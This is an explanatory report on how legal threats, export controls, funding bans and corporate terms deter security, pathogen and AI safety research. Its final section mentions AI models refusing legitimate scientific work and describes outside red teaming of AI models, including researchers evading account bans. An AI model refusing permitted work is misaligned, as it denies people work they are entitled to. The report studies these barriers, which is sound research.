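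In *RIAA/SDMI Legal Threat Letter (April 9, 2001)*, sent less than three weeks before the talk, Matthew Oppenheim (2001) urged Felten to withdraw the paper. Oppenheim was a lawyer for the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) and secretary of the group that had run the contest. He argued that the contest rules allowed people to attack the music samples but not to publish what they learned, so publication could expose the team to legal action under the DMCA. He added that one watermark was already in commercial use and that the paper could lead directly to illegal copying. He sent copies to Princeton's general counsel, the workshop's program chair, and the commanding officer of the Naval Research Laboratory, where the chair worked.

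The letter set off two weeks of negotiations. The researchers' lawyers, Tien, Scarselli and colleagues (2001), describe them in *Plaintiffs' Brief in Opposition to RIAA, SDMI and Verance's Motion to Dismiss*. Princeton's lawyer consulted the parties daily and sometimes hourly. Rice University, which employed some of the authors, hired outside counsel. Xerox, which employed another, made clear that it did not want to be drawn into a lawsuit. A lawyer for Verance, which had developed one of the watermarks, argued that a description in an academic paper could itself be a forbidden "technology."

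The team withdrew. Felten (2001) told the workshop that litigation was costly and uncertain "regardless of the merits of the other side's case." Schauer's theory predicts this reasoning. The employers and organizers also faced legal risk but had less to gain from the paper than its authors did.

Felten's team and USENIX, an association that publishes computing research, sued for the right to publish the paper. The RIAA then promised not to sue over it, and the team presented it at a USENIX conference in August 2001. A judge dismissed the case that November. The government had told the court that the DMCA did not apply to scientists trying to study such technologies, according to *Security Researchers Drop Scientific Censorship Case* (2002) by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group that supported the lawsuit. The researchers accepted the assurances and did not appeal,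 so no court decided whether the DMCA covered such a paper.

Other people had already become cautious. Tien and colleagues report that the workshop's organizers decided to hold the next meeting in Europe because of the DMCA. A foreign engineer resigned from a USENIX committee, and another foreign researcher decided not to submit a paper to a workshop. They had reason to worry, because the FBI had arrested a Russian programmer at a conference in Nevada that July for allegedly violating the DMCA. But the lawyers had to show a continuing chilling effect for their case to proceed, and they named only a few people who had changed their plans.

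### Asking 75 companies for permission

Anecdotes like these left room for doubt. When researchers later asked for a broader exemption from section 1201, the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, replied that the researchers had produced little evidence that anyone had declined to do good-faith research (tests intended to find and report flaws without causing harm). It added that almost all software companies already had procedures for working with outside researchers.

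Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues tested both claims in *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research* (2017). They recruited two academics and two independent researchers, all with established reputations, to ask 75 companies for permission to test a consumer product. Three other researchers agreed to help but withdrew, two because they feared retribution from companies.

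Only 15 companies gave permission. Academics got it from 13 of the 38 companies they asked, and independent researchers from two of 37. Twelve of the 15 companies wanted advance warning of any findings, four wanted editorial control over the published report, and only two set no conditions.

The academics may have done better partly because of the companies they approached. In the main comparison, which excluded some companies that had not responded or had insisted on a phone call, 15 of the academics' 33 companies had a public policy on handling reports of flaws, compared with three of the independents' 20. Companies with such policies seemed more willing to agree, though the sample was too small to be sure. The academics also sent letters to companies that ignored their emails, while one of the independents did not.

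Five companies refused outright, and most of the others never gave a clear answer. Asking permission is therefore a poor way to remove legal risk, especially for someone without a university's support. These results do not show how many companies would sue, since one that ignores an email might not.

### How many researchers hold back?

Gamero-Garrido and colleagues also surveyed people who had posted to mailing lists about security flaws. Of the 1,369 they invited, 110 gave usable answers:

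- 49 percent had feared legal action over their research.
- 38 percent agreed that legal concerns had led them not to study a particular target.
- About 26 percent had changed or dropped a project because of this fear.
- 22 percent had received a legal threat, and two people had been defendants in court.

The questionnaire listed legal concerns alongside four ordinary reasons for rejecting a target, such as a lack of data or time. Respondents were 1.5 times as likely to agree strongly with the legal reason as with the others. This difference makes it less likely that they were just agreeing with whatever the researchers suggested. In written comments, one person said they had destroyed their notes, and another said they had kept a flaw secret for a decade.

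The low response rate limits what these percentages can show. The 26 percent represents about 29 people, or 2 percent of those invited. Some answers were also inconsistent. A quarter of those who said they had never feared legal action said legal concerns had kept them from studying a target.

A working group convened by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, ran a larger survey of 414 researchers in 2016. In NTIA's *Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions*, 60 percent cited the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a company to disclose a flaw. This result is often cited as showing that 60 percent of researchers fear legal action, but the question did not cover whether they had actually held back for this reason, or whether the threat affected their decisions to look for flaws. In practice, 92 percent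 generally coordinated with the company or a third party, and only 4 percent typically told nobody. The report concludes that fear was not a barrier "per se" but might change how people disclosed flaws, and warns that the survey probably attracted people with experience of disclosure.

Legal threats have continued since then. *Under Pressure* (Dissent Doe and Whittaker, 2026) surveyed 90 security researchers and 22 journalists, and about half of each group had received a legal threat. That is more than double the share in the 2017 survey, but it does not show that threats became more common, because the organizers advertised the survey as being about threats, which was likely to attract people who had received them.

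Among the respondents who had received legal threats, 63 percent did not retract or change their work. Some of those who did said their employers had made the decision. Of all respondents, 44 percent said fear of threats had affected their work, but this included threats from criminals, which no change in computer crime law would remove.

### The Wassenaar controls on intrusion software

Export controls became a problem for security researchers again in December 2013. The 41 countries that coordinate their export controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to restrict tools related to "intrusion software" after reports that European companies had sold spyware to repressive governments. The definition covered software designed to evade monitoring or defeat a device's protections in order to extract data or change how a program runs.

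The Wassenaar Arrangement controlled systems for creating, operating or delivering intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself. This exclusion was meant to spare ordinary users and researchers, but the control on technology still caused problems for researchers, who often need to explain how someone could exploit a flaw to show a company that it is real. If the company is abroad, the explanation might count as an export of controlled technology.

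In May 2015 the Commerce Department published a draft rule that would have required a license to export certain security products to any country except Canada. The department would generally have refused licenses for products that could exploit previously unknown flaws. Security companies objected that they would need permission to share urgent information with their own foreign employees. Google estimated that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licenses. The department received more than 260 comments, most of them critical, and agreed to rewrite the rule.

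The United States then asked the other Wassenaar members to change the text. Katie Moussouris, who founded a company that helps organizations handle reports of security flaws, joined the American negotiators and later wrote *Vulnerability Disclosure Deja Vu*. In December 2017 the members exempted technology shared to disclose flaws or respond to security incidents. A revised US rule, in effect since March 2022, allows most exports of cybersecurity products without a license but keeps tighter limits on sales to certain countries and government users.

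The 2015 draft never took effect, so it did not directly affect American research, but there was at least one sign of a chill elsewhere. In September 2015 Hewlett-Packard stopped sponsoring a hacking contest in Tokyo because it found Japan's version of the controls too complicated. The final compromise still aimed to limit spyware sales, a goal few of the critics opposed. Officials could have avoided much of the dispute by consulting security researchers before 2013.

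### Exemptions, prosecution policy and bug bounties

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress may exempt some activities from section 1201's ban on breaking digital locks. In October 2015 the Librarian exempted good-faith security research on consumer devices, vehicles and some medical devices, but most of the exemption took effect a year later. The 2018 version covered more kinds of computers. The exemption is temporary and does not cover supplying tools for breaking locks. It does not protect researchers from liability under other laws or for breaching a contract that forbids testing.

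In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, holding that people do not violate it merely by misusing information they are entitled to access. In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, which it defined as testing meant to find or fix flaws, designed to avoid harm, and used mainly to improve security. Finding a flaw and demanding money to keep it quiet does not qualify. The policy does not bind state prosecutors or stop companies from suing, and a later administration could withdraw it.

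Companies and agencies can also invite research through bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws. Many include a legal safe harbor for people who follow the program's rules. More than 1,400 people registered for the Pentagon's first bounty program in 2016, and they found 138 flaws that qualified for payment. Evidently, many people will test even military websites with permission, but the turnout doesn't show whether the money or the legal protection attracted them. In the NTIA survey, only 15 percent of researchers expected payment for reporting a flaw, while 70 percent expected regular communication about it.

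No study has measured whether the exemption or the 2022 policy led people to do more research. Most of the surveys came too early, and none followed the same researchers over time. The best recent evidence comes from *Sticking their heads out above the parapets* (Park and Thomas, 2026), which draws on interviews with 36 researchers in the United States and Britain about 130 projects and incidents, and with eight professionals who help researchers in legal trouble.

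Some researchers had abandoned projects or kept their findings secret. In *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research*, Pisaniello, Park and Thomas (2026) report that interviewees cited contract law most often as a legal risk, well ahead of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the DMCA. The copyright exemption and the prosecution policy do not override a website's terms of service, which may help explain why the reforms have not reassured everyone. Some researchers also doubted that protections based on informal decisions or nonbinding guidance would last.

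Park and Thomas chose interviewees who had experienced legal risk, and the incidents they described spanned more than three decades. The interviews therefore cannot show whether the chilling effect has weakened since 2015 or how many researchers now work without worrying about the law.

According to the interviews, some researchers still look for flaws but keep them in private stockpiles instead of reporting them. Counts of published research would miss this behavior. It is harmful because companies cannot fix flaws they don't know about, and criminals or foreign governments may try to steal or buy the stockpiles. One researcher turned down a large sum from a stranger who wanted the stockpile and the researcher's silence. *Above the Parapets* (2026), an article by disclose.io, a group that campaigns for legal protection for security researchers, says that three of those interviewed had received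 such offers.

One lawyer said that companies often dropped their legal threats as soon as a researcher had a lawyer, which suggests that some never intended to sue. Researchers had more mixed experiences with university lawyers, whose job is to protect the university.

### China's reporting rule

Chinese rules that took effect in September 2021 require a company that learns of a security flaw in its product to report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours. The rules encourage but do not require researchers to report flaws to the ministry. Researchers generally may not publish a flaw before the company has fixed it, or share an undisclosed flaw with any foreign organization or person except the product's maker.

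In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud computing division reported a serious flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of free software, to the American foundation that maintains it. China's industry ministry then suspended a cybersecurity partnership with the division for six months because it had not promptly told the government. The engineer had followed normal international practice, and China's new rules on reporting flaws still allowed researchers to notify a foreign maker. Even so, a company that wanted to avoid a similar penalty might require its researchers to clear every foreign report with its lawyers.

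Early reporting could help the Chinese government protect its networks, but it could also give government hackers time to use a flaw before the maker fixes it. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rule had probably contributed to Chinese hackers' growing use of previously unknown flaws. Under American law, researchers mainly risk lawsuits or prosecution over how they find and publish flaws, while the Chinese rule also limits whom they may tell. If Chinese researchers now tell foreign colleagues about fewer flaws, much of that decline is a direct effect of the rule, but a drop in reports to foreign makers would be a chilling effect because those reports remain lawful.

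## Pathogen research rules from the 1970s to the 2026 US funding ban

The first modern limits on risky biology came from biologists. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different species, and some feared that bacteria carrying this recombinant DNA might spread disease or cause cancer. In July 1974 a committee led by Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, asked scientists worldwide to postpone certain experiments until they knew more about the risks. About 140 people met the following February at Asilomar, a conference center in California, and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to its estimated danger. In June 1976 the NIH issued guidelines based on this principle for the research it funded.

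Later experiments suggested the danger was much smaller than feared, and the NIH began relaxing the guidelines in 1978. Recombinant DNA became a standard tool of biology and the basis of a new industry, so people often cite Asilomar as a restriction that caused no lasting loss. That is probably right, although the field's later growth doesn't show how much sooner results might have come without the restriction. Conditions were also favorable, since scientists had chosen which experiments to postpone, most of the work stopped only briefly, and the NIH could ease the rules as evidence came in.

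The guidelines have lasted half a century. The draft policy in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would replace them, covering all biohazards and reducing paperwork for low-risk research.

### The bird flu papers of 2011

In 2011 two NIH-funded laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, announced that they had made H5N1 bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets. Fouchier called his virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make." According to Undark's *The Elusive Payoff of Gain-of-Function Research*, only about 600 people had caught H5N1 by early 2013, but an estimated half or more had died. Some experts think that estimate is too high. Virologists had disagreed about whether the virus could adapt to mammals without losing its fitness, and the experiments suggested that it could.

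Michael Imperiale, a virologist at the University of Michigan, sat on the advisory board that first wanted to remove details from the papers and then voted to publish them. He told Undark that he changed his mind because the results might help health officials watch for dangerous viruses in nature. The decision left him exhausted and wondering, "what if something bad does happen?"

Flu researchers had meanwhile stopped this work voluntarily. According to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*, they resumed in January 2013, and the government published new policies for research on H5N1 and certain other pathogens a month later. Both papers appeared in full, so the dispute affected the rules for later research more than what scientists could read.

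Those rules at first covered only 15 pathogens. In September 2014 the government told universities to look for risky projects as well. Officials had recently checked a few hundred projects on the 15 pathogens and found that only a handful needed special attention (Medical Xpress, 2014). A rule limited to those few would have had a small direct effect.

### The pause and the reviews that followed

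Several accidents in the summer of 2014 strengthened the case for stricter rules. Dozens of employees at a CDC laboratory may have come into contact with anthrax, six vials of smallpox virus turned up in an unsecured NIH storeroom, and the CDC admitted shipping a dangerous flu virus by mistake. That July, about 20 people, most of them academics, met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and called for a formal assessment of the risks and benefits of gain-of-function research. Hundreds of scientists signed their statement, but hundreds also signed a rival one in which a group called Scientists for Science expressed confidence in existing safety standards.

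The funding pause of October 2014 covered roughly 18 projects. The NIH later released seven, leaving about 11 on hold. The pause also affected scientists whose research it did not target. Christopher Brooke, a virologist at the University of Illinois, told Undark that the government held up one of his grants for a few months, although he considered his flu strain low-risk. Seema Lakdawala, whose viruses the police came to collect in 2017, had cut back her work with dangerous pathogens when she opened her own laboratory in 2015.

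In December 2017 the government lifted the pause and began sending risky proposals to an anonymous committee in the Department of Health and Human Services. Klotz and Koblentz thought the committee's principles were reasonable but wanted a stronger review process.

The process could take years. In February 2022 a research team asked the NIH for money to study mutations that had arisen naturally in the Covid-19 virus. Expert reviewers supported the proposal, but the NIH sent it to the special committee over the team's objections. With no template to follow, the scientists spent hundreds of hours on documents. The committee rejected the proposal in July 2024, partly because so much time had passed that the results might no longer be useful. Imperiale looked at a description of the project for Undark and said he would need more information to judge whether it was dangerous. He had no doubt that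 the review had taken too long.

Anice Lowen, a virologist at Emory University, said that funders' and reviewers' expectations can change after an election or bad press, even when the written rules stay the same. A student who chose a topic when it was acceptable may find two or three years later that the results are hard to publish.

Others thought the government was too lenient. According to *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know, NIH managers flagged experiments that EcoHealth Alliance, an American nonprofit, proposed in 2016 with Chinese partners, but an internal committee let them go ahead despite the pause. The group's complaint is compatible with the virologists', because a confusing review can delay safe studies and still let risky ones through.

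The Biden administration announced a replacement in May 2024. Marc Lipsitch, who had helped organize the Cambridge meeting, gave it an A minus and called it "a lot clearer and more specific" than the old guidance, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2024). He was disappointed that the public would not get detailed information about the riskiest projects. The policy was due to take effect in May 2025, but President Trump ordered a new one that month.

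### The suspensions of 2025

Trump's order of May 5, 2025 called for an end to federal funding of dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China, and for a suspension elsewhere until a new policy was ready. Two days later, the NIH stopped accepting new applications for such research. Its *Implementation Update* (2025), dated June 18, told everyone the agency funded to identify any of their projects that met the order's definition and report them by June 30. The NIH would not consider requests for exceptions.

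The NIH then suspended more than 40 awards. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, counted at least 22 tuberculosis projects among them. It also cited a letter, obtained by *Science*, in which the NIH's deputy director, Matthew Memoli, told the White House that the agency might suspend 172 more awards. Citing *The Washington Post*, the group said Memoli had added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that the agency's own reviewers considered safe.

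Twelve of the tuberculosis awards were on the list because of a clause about making a pathogen resistant to treatment. Treatment Action Group says that most of the suspended studies used common techniques to study how the bacterium resists antibiotics, survives treatment or evades the immune system. That clause alone could cover some of this research, but the order applied only if a project could also have "significant societal consequences". The group argues that these studies posed no substantial risk compared with tuberculosis itself, which killed about 1.3 million people in a year.

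The suspensions went far beyond the research that had started the controversy. In late 2024, an NIH spokesperson told Undark that the agency was funding no studies that might create a more dangerous potential pandemic pathogen. If that was correct, the 40 awards were included because the new definition was much broader or because officials read it broadly.

The scientists whose awards the NIH suspended had no choice, so any chilling effect would appear among other scientists who saw the list and dropped similar plans. The American Society for Microbiology protested that the suspended research was already closely scrutinized, but neither it nor Treatment Action Group measured how other scientists reacted.

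Supporters of tighter control were unhappy too, and doubted that the government would ever properly restrict gain-of-function research. By September 2025 the deadlines for a new policy had passed, and Reason (2025) reported signs that the NIH was still funding some risky virology. Tuberculosis researchers, meanwhile, had lost their funding.

### What the July 2026 policy prohibits

The government released the new policy on July 28, 2026. The text published by ASPR bars federal funding for research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes in a biological agent:

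1. More harmful effects.
2. A weaker immune response to the agent, or less effective vaccines against it.
3. Resistance to medicines or agricultural treatments, or an ability to escape detection.
4. Greater stability or easier spread.
5. A change in the hosts or tissues it can infect.
6. Greater susceptibility to it among people, animals or plants.
7. The return of an eradicated or extinct agent.

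The ban covers research with one of these outcomes only if it could also cause "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge in hospital admissions that overwhelms the health system. Economic damage can also count, including trade losses in an important farm product.

The policy is broader than the 2025 order. The order covered research that sought or achieved a listed outcome, and the policy adds research with a substantial risk of one. The sixth outcome is no longer limited to human populations. The policy also drops the order's opening description of the research as work that makes an agent more harmful or more transmissible.

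The ban is one of four funding categories:

| Research | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function research, as defined above | Prohibited |
| Research that "could potentially" have a listed outcome and serious consequences | Allowed only after a review board checks that it is not in the prohibited category |
| Research in a country of concern, or abroad by an institution or person of concern | Prohibited |
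| Other research abroad that could reasonably pose a threat, in a country with inadequate oversight | Allowed only after the agency assesses the threat and the institution's ability to oversee the work |

Research done entirely on a computer is largely outside the ban. A scientist can use federal money to develop biological software or design a new form of a biological agent, unless an entity of concern is involved. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make the agent. The White House will convene a group to monitor developments that combine biology and artificial intelligence.

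Privately funded research is not prohibited either, because a full ban would need a new law. But a university that receives federal life sciences money must look for such research in all its laboratories and report it to the government every year.

### Attestations, audits and penalties

Before applying for federal money, the lead scientist must state in writing whether the project meets the definition of dangerous or potentially dangerous gain-of-function research, and the university must confirm the answer. If the scientist thinks the project may qualify, an internal panel of at least five experts helps prepare a first analysis of its risks and benefits. If an agency then considers funding the project, it needs a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risks.

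These documents go to a single review board for the whole government, which should make its recommendation within 90 days "to the extent practicable." Emergency or national security projects can get a 30-day target. Even if the board takes a few months longer than planned, it will be much faster than the old committee, which spent more than two years on the coronavirus proposal, counting preparation. However, the 90 days begin only when the board has the documents. The board must also publish a yearly report and name its members, whereas the old committee's members were anonymous.

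The board may audit up to 25 percent of negative answers each year. If it audited the full 25 percent at random, a scientist who submitted four proposals would have a 68 percent chance of at least one audit (1 − 0.75<sup>4</sup>). A scientist or university that gives a false answer can lose existing grants and become ineligible for federal life sciences funds for up to five years. Every award must also state that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay. That term comes from the False Claims Act, under which people who make false statements to get federal money can owe triple damages.

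A scientist can be punished without having lied. If a project unexpectedly meets the definition of prohibited research, the scientist must stop at once and tell the agency within 24 hours. A scientist who fails to recognize the problem can be punished in the same way as one who fails to report it. The government may also treat one scientist's violation as the university's, which gives administrators a strong reason to refuse doubtful projects.

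These incentives encourage scientists to declare too many studies. A scientist risks their career by wrongly answering "no" but loses only some months by wrongly answering "maybe". Cautious scientists will send harmless studies to the board, which will then have less time for dangerous ones, or they will pick topics for which the answer is obviously "no", which would be a chilling effect.

### Unclear wording and missing guidance

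ASPR describes the policy as a "single, clear standard" that replaces several complex and subjective ones. But the policy gives no figure for the "substantial risk" that leads to a ban, or for the "non-trivial likelihood" that experts are supposed to look for in potential cases. It also allows potentially dangerous research after review, yet defines the required safety plan as one that does not show how to carry out such research.

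Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether seasonal flu could soon evade the current vaccine. The second outcome on the list seems to apply, and a bad flu season can fill hospitals. The policy does not prohibit the development of essential medical products, and under a footnote, officials should weigh possible medical benefits against the harm. But the policy doesn't explain whether a study several years away from producing a vaccine counts as development. One agency might exempt the study, another might send it to the board, and a third might refuse to fund it.

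Lipsitch's concern that agencies could apply the policy too loosely or too strictly is therefore well founded. He had also supported the 2025 order only cautiously, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, while other experts called its wording vague and overly broad. Opponents suspect that the breadth is deliberate. The Society of Environmental Journalists reports that Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thinks the 2026 policy is meant "to put a chill on all kinds of research" on infectious disease. The administration would reject that description, since its policy explicitly supports life sciences research and international collaboration.

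Guidance from the funding agencies could settle many of these questions. The policy sets two conflicting deadlines for issuing it, 120 days (mid-November 2026) in its implementation section and 180 days (mid-January 2027) in its opening section. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page listed no guidance on the new policy in early September 2026, and none seems to have appeared by early December.

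The delay affects people whose projects have been on hold since 2025. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) explains that flagged research stays paused until both the guidance and the review board are in place. Some tuberculosis researchers may therefore have waited well over a year to learn whether the government considers their work dangerous. A doctoral student can't easily wait that long, so some of these projects may not resume even if the board approves them.

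No survey or publication count has yet measured the policy's effect. The evidence that it chills research consists of predictions, many of them from scientists who opposed the policy.

### The case for the ban

The strongest reason for a ban is the chance that a laboratory accident could start a pandemic. In a 2014 paper, Lipsitch and a co-author used records of laboratory infections to argue that each study carries a small risk of setting off a chain of transmission. That risk adds up across laboratories and years. As a hypothetical example, if each laboratory had a 0.2 percent chance per year of infecting a worker with an altered virus, ten laboratories working for ten years would have about an 18 percent chance of at least one infection (1 − 0.998<sup>100</sup>). If one infection in ten led to a pandemic, the chance of a pandemic would be about 2 percent. Few medical benefits would justify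 a 2 percent chance of millions of deaths.

The argument depends on its inputs, and some prominent virologists replied that Lipsitch had misread the infection records. Undark cites a count of more than 2,300 laboratory-acquired infections between 1979 and 2015, in labs at all biosafety levels. Most involved pathogens that were never going to cause a pandemic, so the count is a poor guide to the danger from altered flu viruses.

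Covid-19 made the risk seem less theoretical. Many experts accept that the pandemic might have begun with an accident at a laboratory in Wuhan, while many virologists think the evidence favors natural spread from animals. Ralph Baric, who had collaborated with the Wuhan laboratory, told Congress that its scientists had been irresponsible to grow bat coronaviruses under relatively light precautions. A government could conclude that a laboratory could cause a similar pandemic without knowing how Covid-19 began.

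Supporters of the ban also doubt that the research has achieved much. When Trump signed the 2025 order, NIH director Jay Bhattacharya said the research "does not protect us from pandemics." Lipsitch argues that viruses evolve under different pressures in nature than in a laboratory, and that the same mutation can have different effects in different strains. One mutation crippled a common flu virus in the laboratory but helped it in the wild after the virus had evolved further. He says the H5N1 experiments produced no new information that anyone could have used to develop countermeasures for people.

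Kawaoka disagrees, and says his work showed that countries should stockpile bird flu vaccines. Troy Sutton, whose ferret study the NIH turned down, argues that the exact mutations matter less than what they do. The two laboratories found different mutations in the same part of the virus, and he says health agencies now prioritize new strains with changes there when they assess risks and develop vaccines. This is a real use, but it doesn't show the experiments were necessary. Imperiale, who voted to publish them, points out that governments could simply stockpile vaccines as a precaution. He thinks the rarity of such experiments suggests scientists usually don't need them.

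If the benefits are this uncertain, banning the few most dangerous experiments would do little harm. Imperiale estimates that perhaps a dozen laboratories in the world do this work. The greater harm would come from losing related research on vaccines, drug resistance and immunity, which has much clearer benefits. Allen Segal of ASM told CIDRAP (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) that the country should pay for safer facilities and training rather than ban research that could help detect, prevent and treat illness.

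A national ban may also push dangerous research abroad. Baric worries that virology will shift to countries with weaker rules. The policy bars federal money for dangerous gain-of-function research in the US and abroad, but it can't stop foreign governments from funding it.

### Mirror life

The policy also restricts work on mirror organisms, which nobody has yet made. Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, and life on Earth uses mostly one form of each. Its proteins are made of left-handed amino acids, for example, and the sugars in its DNA are right-handed. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms throughout.

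In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria could be exceptionally dangerous. Immune systems recognize invaders largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to respond to mirror-image ones. The viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack mirror bacteria either. The scientists thought creating mirror bacteria was probably at least a decade away and recommended that nobody try unless new evidence showed it to be safe.

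The 2026 policy covers mirror organisms in a footnote to the first prohibited outcome, more harmful effects. A mirror bacterium would be a new organism, not a more harmful version of an existing one, so it fits this category awkwardly, but the footnote makes clear that the policy is meant to cover it. Like the rest of the policy, the ban applies only to federal funding.

The advantage of acting this early is that no laboratory has to close, no student loses a half-finished thesis, and no company depends on the product. The scientists at Asilomar also acted early, but they postponed experiments that they already knew how to do and expected to resume.

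An early ban can still deter lawful work. Chemists study individual mirror-image molecules as possible drugs, partly because the body breaks them down slowly. These molecules cannot reproduce, and the footnote mentions only the creation of organisms, so this research should remain eligible for funding. But some of it could also make a mirror organism easier to create, and the policy does not specify when research becomes preparation for creating one. The NIH could check for a deterrent effect by comparing the number of proposals on mirror-image molecules before and after July 2026.

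## Obstacles to independent safety research on AI

The company that makes a commercial AI model usually controls every copy, so a researcher who wants to test it has fewer alternatives than a virologist who loses federal money and can look for a private donor. Many restrictions on AI safety research are therefore private, such as terms of service, account bans and automatic filters, although copyright and criminal law also matter. Researchers have complained about all of these. In 2026 several groups measured how often AI models refuse legitimate scientific work, but nobody has measured a fall in safety research itself.

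### Testing a model on the company's computers

Outsiders who test AI models do much the same job as people who look for security flaws in cars or medical devices. They examine a company's product, often without asking, and publish problems that the company might prefer to keep quiet. Much of this work is red teaming, or testing a system by trying to make it behave harmfully. Outsiders have shown, for example, that language models can leak private information and have political biases.

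Most leading AI models run on their developers' computers, and outsiders need an account to use them, whereas security researchers can often buy a device and take it apart in their own laboratories. An AI developer can limit how many requests outside researchers send, change the model halfway through a study, or close their accounts. The main exceptions are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

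To learn whether a chatbot will help someone build a weapon, a researcher usually has to ask it for that help. The company that runs the chatbot receives the same request a criminal might send, and its rules generally forbid it in either case.

The Justice Department's 2022 promise not to prosecute good-faith researchers covers security testing, but many of the flaws in AI systems are not security flaws. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which campaigns for legal protection for researchers, points out that tests for discrimination or inaccuracy may fall outside such protections.

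### Terms of service and suspended accounts

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, the fullest account of these obstacles, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) found that the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and other companies prohibited much of the research that outsiders were doing. To their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so nobody else can check those cases.

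The paper does describe the case of Reid Southen, an artist who tested whether Midjourney's image generator copied existing works. After he reported that it did, Midjourney repeatedly banned him without warning or refunds. It also changed its terms to threaten legal action against users who try to violate copyright. Under another clause, if a user's infringement costs the company money, "we're going to come find You." Southen opened new accounts, which Midjourney also banned, but he finished the project. He is one of the paper's 23 co-authors. His case shows that a company may punish unwelcome research without preventing its publication.

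Longpre and colleagues also compared the policies of seven companies in early 2024:

| Company | Protection for outside testers | Explains how it enforces its rules | Gives users reasons | Allows appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security and academic safety research, with unclear limits | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | Security research, at the company's discretion | Yes | No | No |
| Meta | Security research, at the company's discretion | No | No | No |
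| Cohere | Adversarial tests, if testers report any harmful output | No | No | No |
| Google | None | No | Some | No |
| Inflection | None | No | Some | Yes |
| Midjourney | None | No | No | Yes |

A promise that applies only at the company's discretion does little to reassure researchers, because the company can see embarrassing results and then decide that the work was not in good faith. OpenAI added its protection for academic safety research after reading a draft of the paper, so at least one company was willing to change its terms when researchers asked.

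Researchers told Longpre and colleagues that the uncertainty affected their choices. Many waited for others to go first and then copied their methods, which fits Penney's theory that chilling effects are largely conformity. Some shared sensitive findings only with close contacts. Researchers were also tempted to study milder problems, such as harmful text instead of more disturbing images. Losing an account can disrupt more than the project that caused the ban, because a researcher's other studies may depend on the same account.

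Much of the research had focused on OpenAI's models and on Meta's Llama models, which researchers could download and test without risking the loss of an account. Some researchers who would have studied other companies' models may therefore have switched to these. That leaves gaps in what is known about the other models, because a flaw in Llama may not exist in a rival's closed model, and tests on Llama cannot show whether the rival's safeguards work.

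This evidence comes from informal conversations among the researchers and their colleagues. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out people who never started such research, so it could understate the deterrent. They were also campaigning for legal protection, which gave them a reason to emphasize the harm. They report that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting their proposal, but a signature does not show that someone dropped a project.

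The fear may be greatest among researchers without connections. In the conference talk *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre (2024) said that researchers outside elite laboratories feared losing their accounts and hurting their chances of a job at the companies they tested. Changing the terms of service would not remove the worry about jobs.

It is hard to tell how much has changed since. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reported that no major developer offered comprehensive protection, but it relied on the same review of seven companies, and there seems to be no newer comparison of their policies. OpenAI's 2024 change to its terms could serve as a natural experiment. If the old terms had deterred research, safety papers testing its models should have increased after the change more than papers testing models from companies that kept their terms,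 but nobody appears to have counted these papers.

### The 2024 copyright petition

In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned the US Copyright Office for an exemption from section 1201, the ban on breaking digital locks. The exemption would have let researchers bypass access controls on generative AI models to study bias, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

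Weiss did not take part in the hearings. Most of the case came from others, including the bug bounty company HackerOne, academics such as Longpre, and the Hacking Policy Council, which lobbies on security research. They wanted a wider exemption for "trustworthiness" research, which would also cover the study of sexual imagery, copyright infringement and other harmful output. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote to stress the value of such research. The Commerce Department's NTIA supported an exemption.

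The opponents included an association of app developers, the organizations that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs, and a coalition of copyright owners. They argued that the exemption could apply to almost any device containing AI, including a television. They also said that the researchers' real problem was the companies' terms of service, which the Copyright Office has no power to change.

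In October 2024 Shira Perlmutter, the head of the U.S. Copyright Office, recommended denying the petition for an exemption, and the Librarian of Congress denied it. In the office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), she accepted that the research was valuable and probably did not infringe copyright. But she concluded that section 1201 probably did not prohibit the methods the researchers had described, such as opening a new account after a ban or testing a model's safeguards with written requests. She also thought that companies' control of their own systems would obstruct the research whatever copyright law allowed; an exemption would not have stopped Midjourney from banning Southen, for example.

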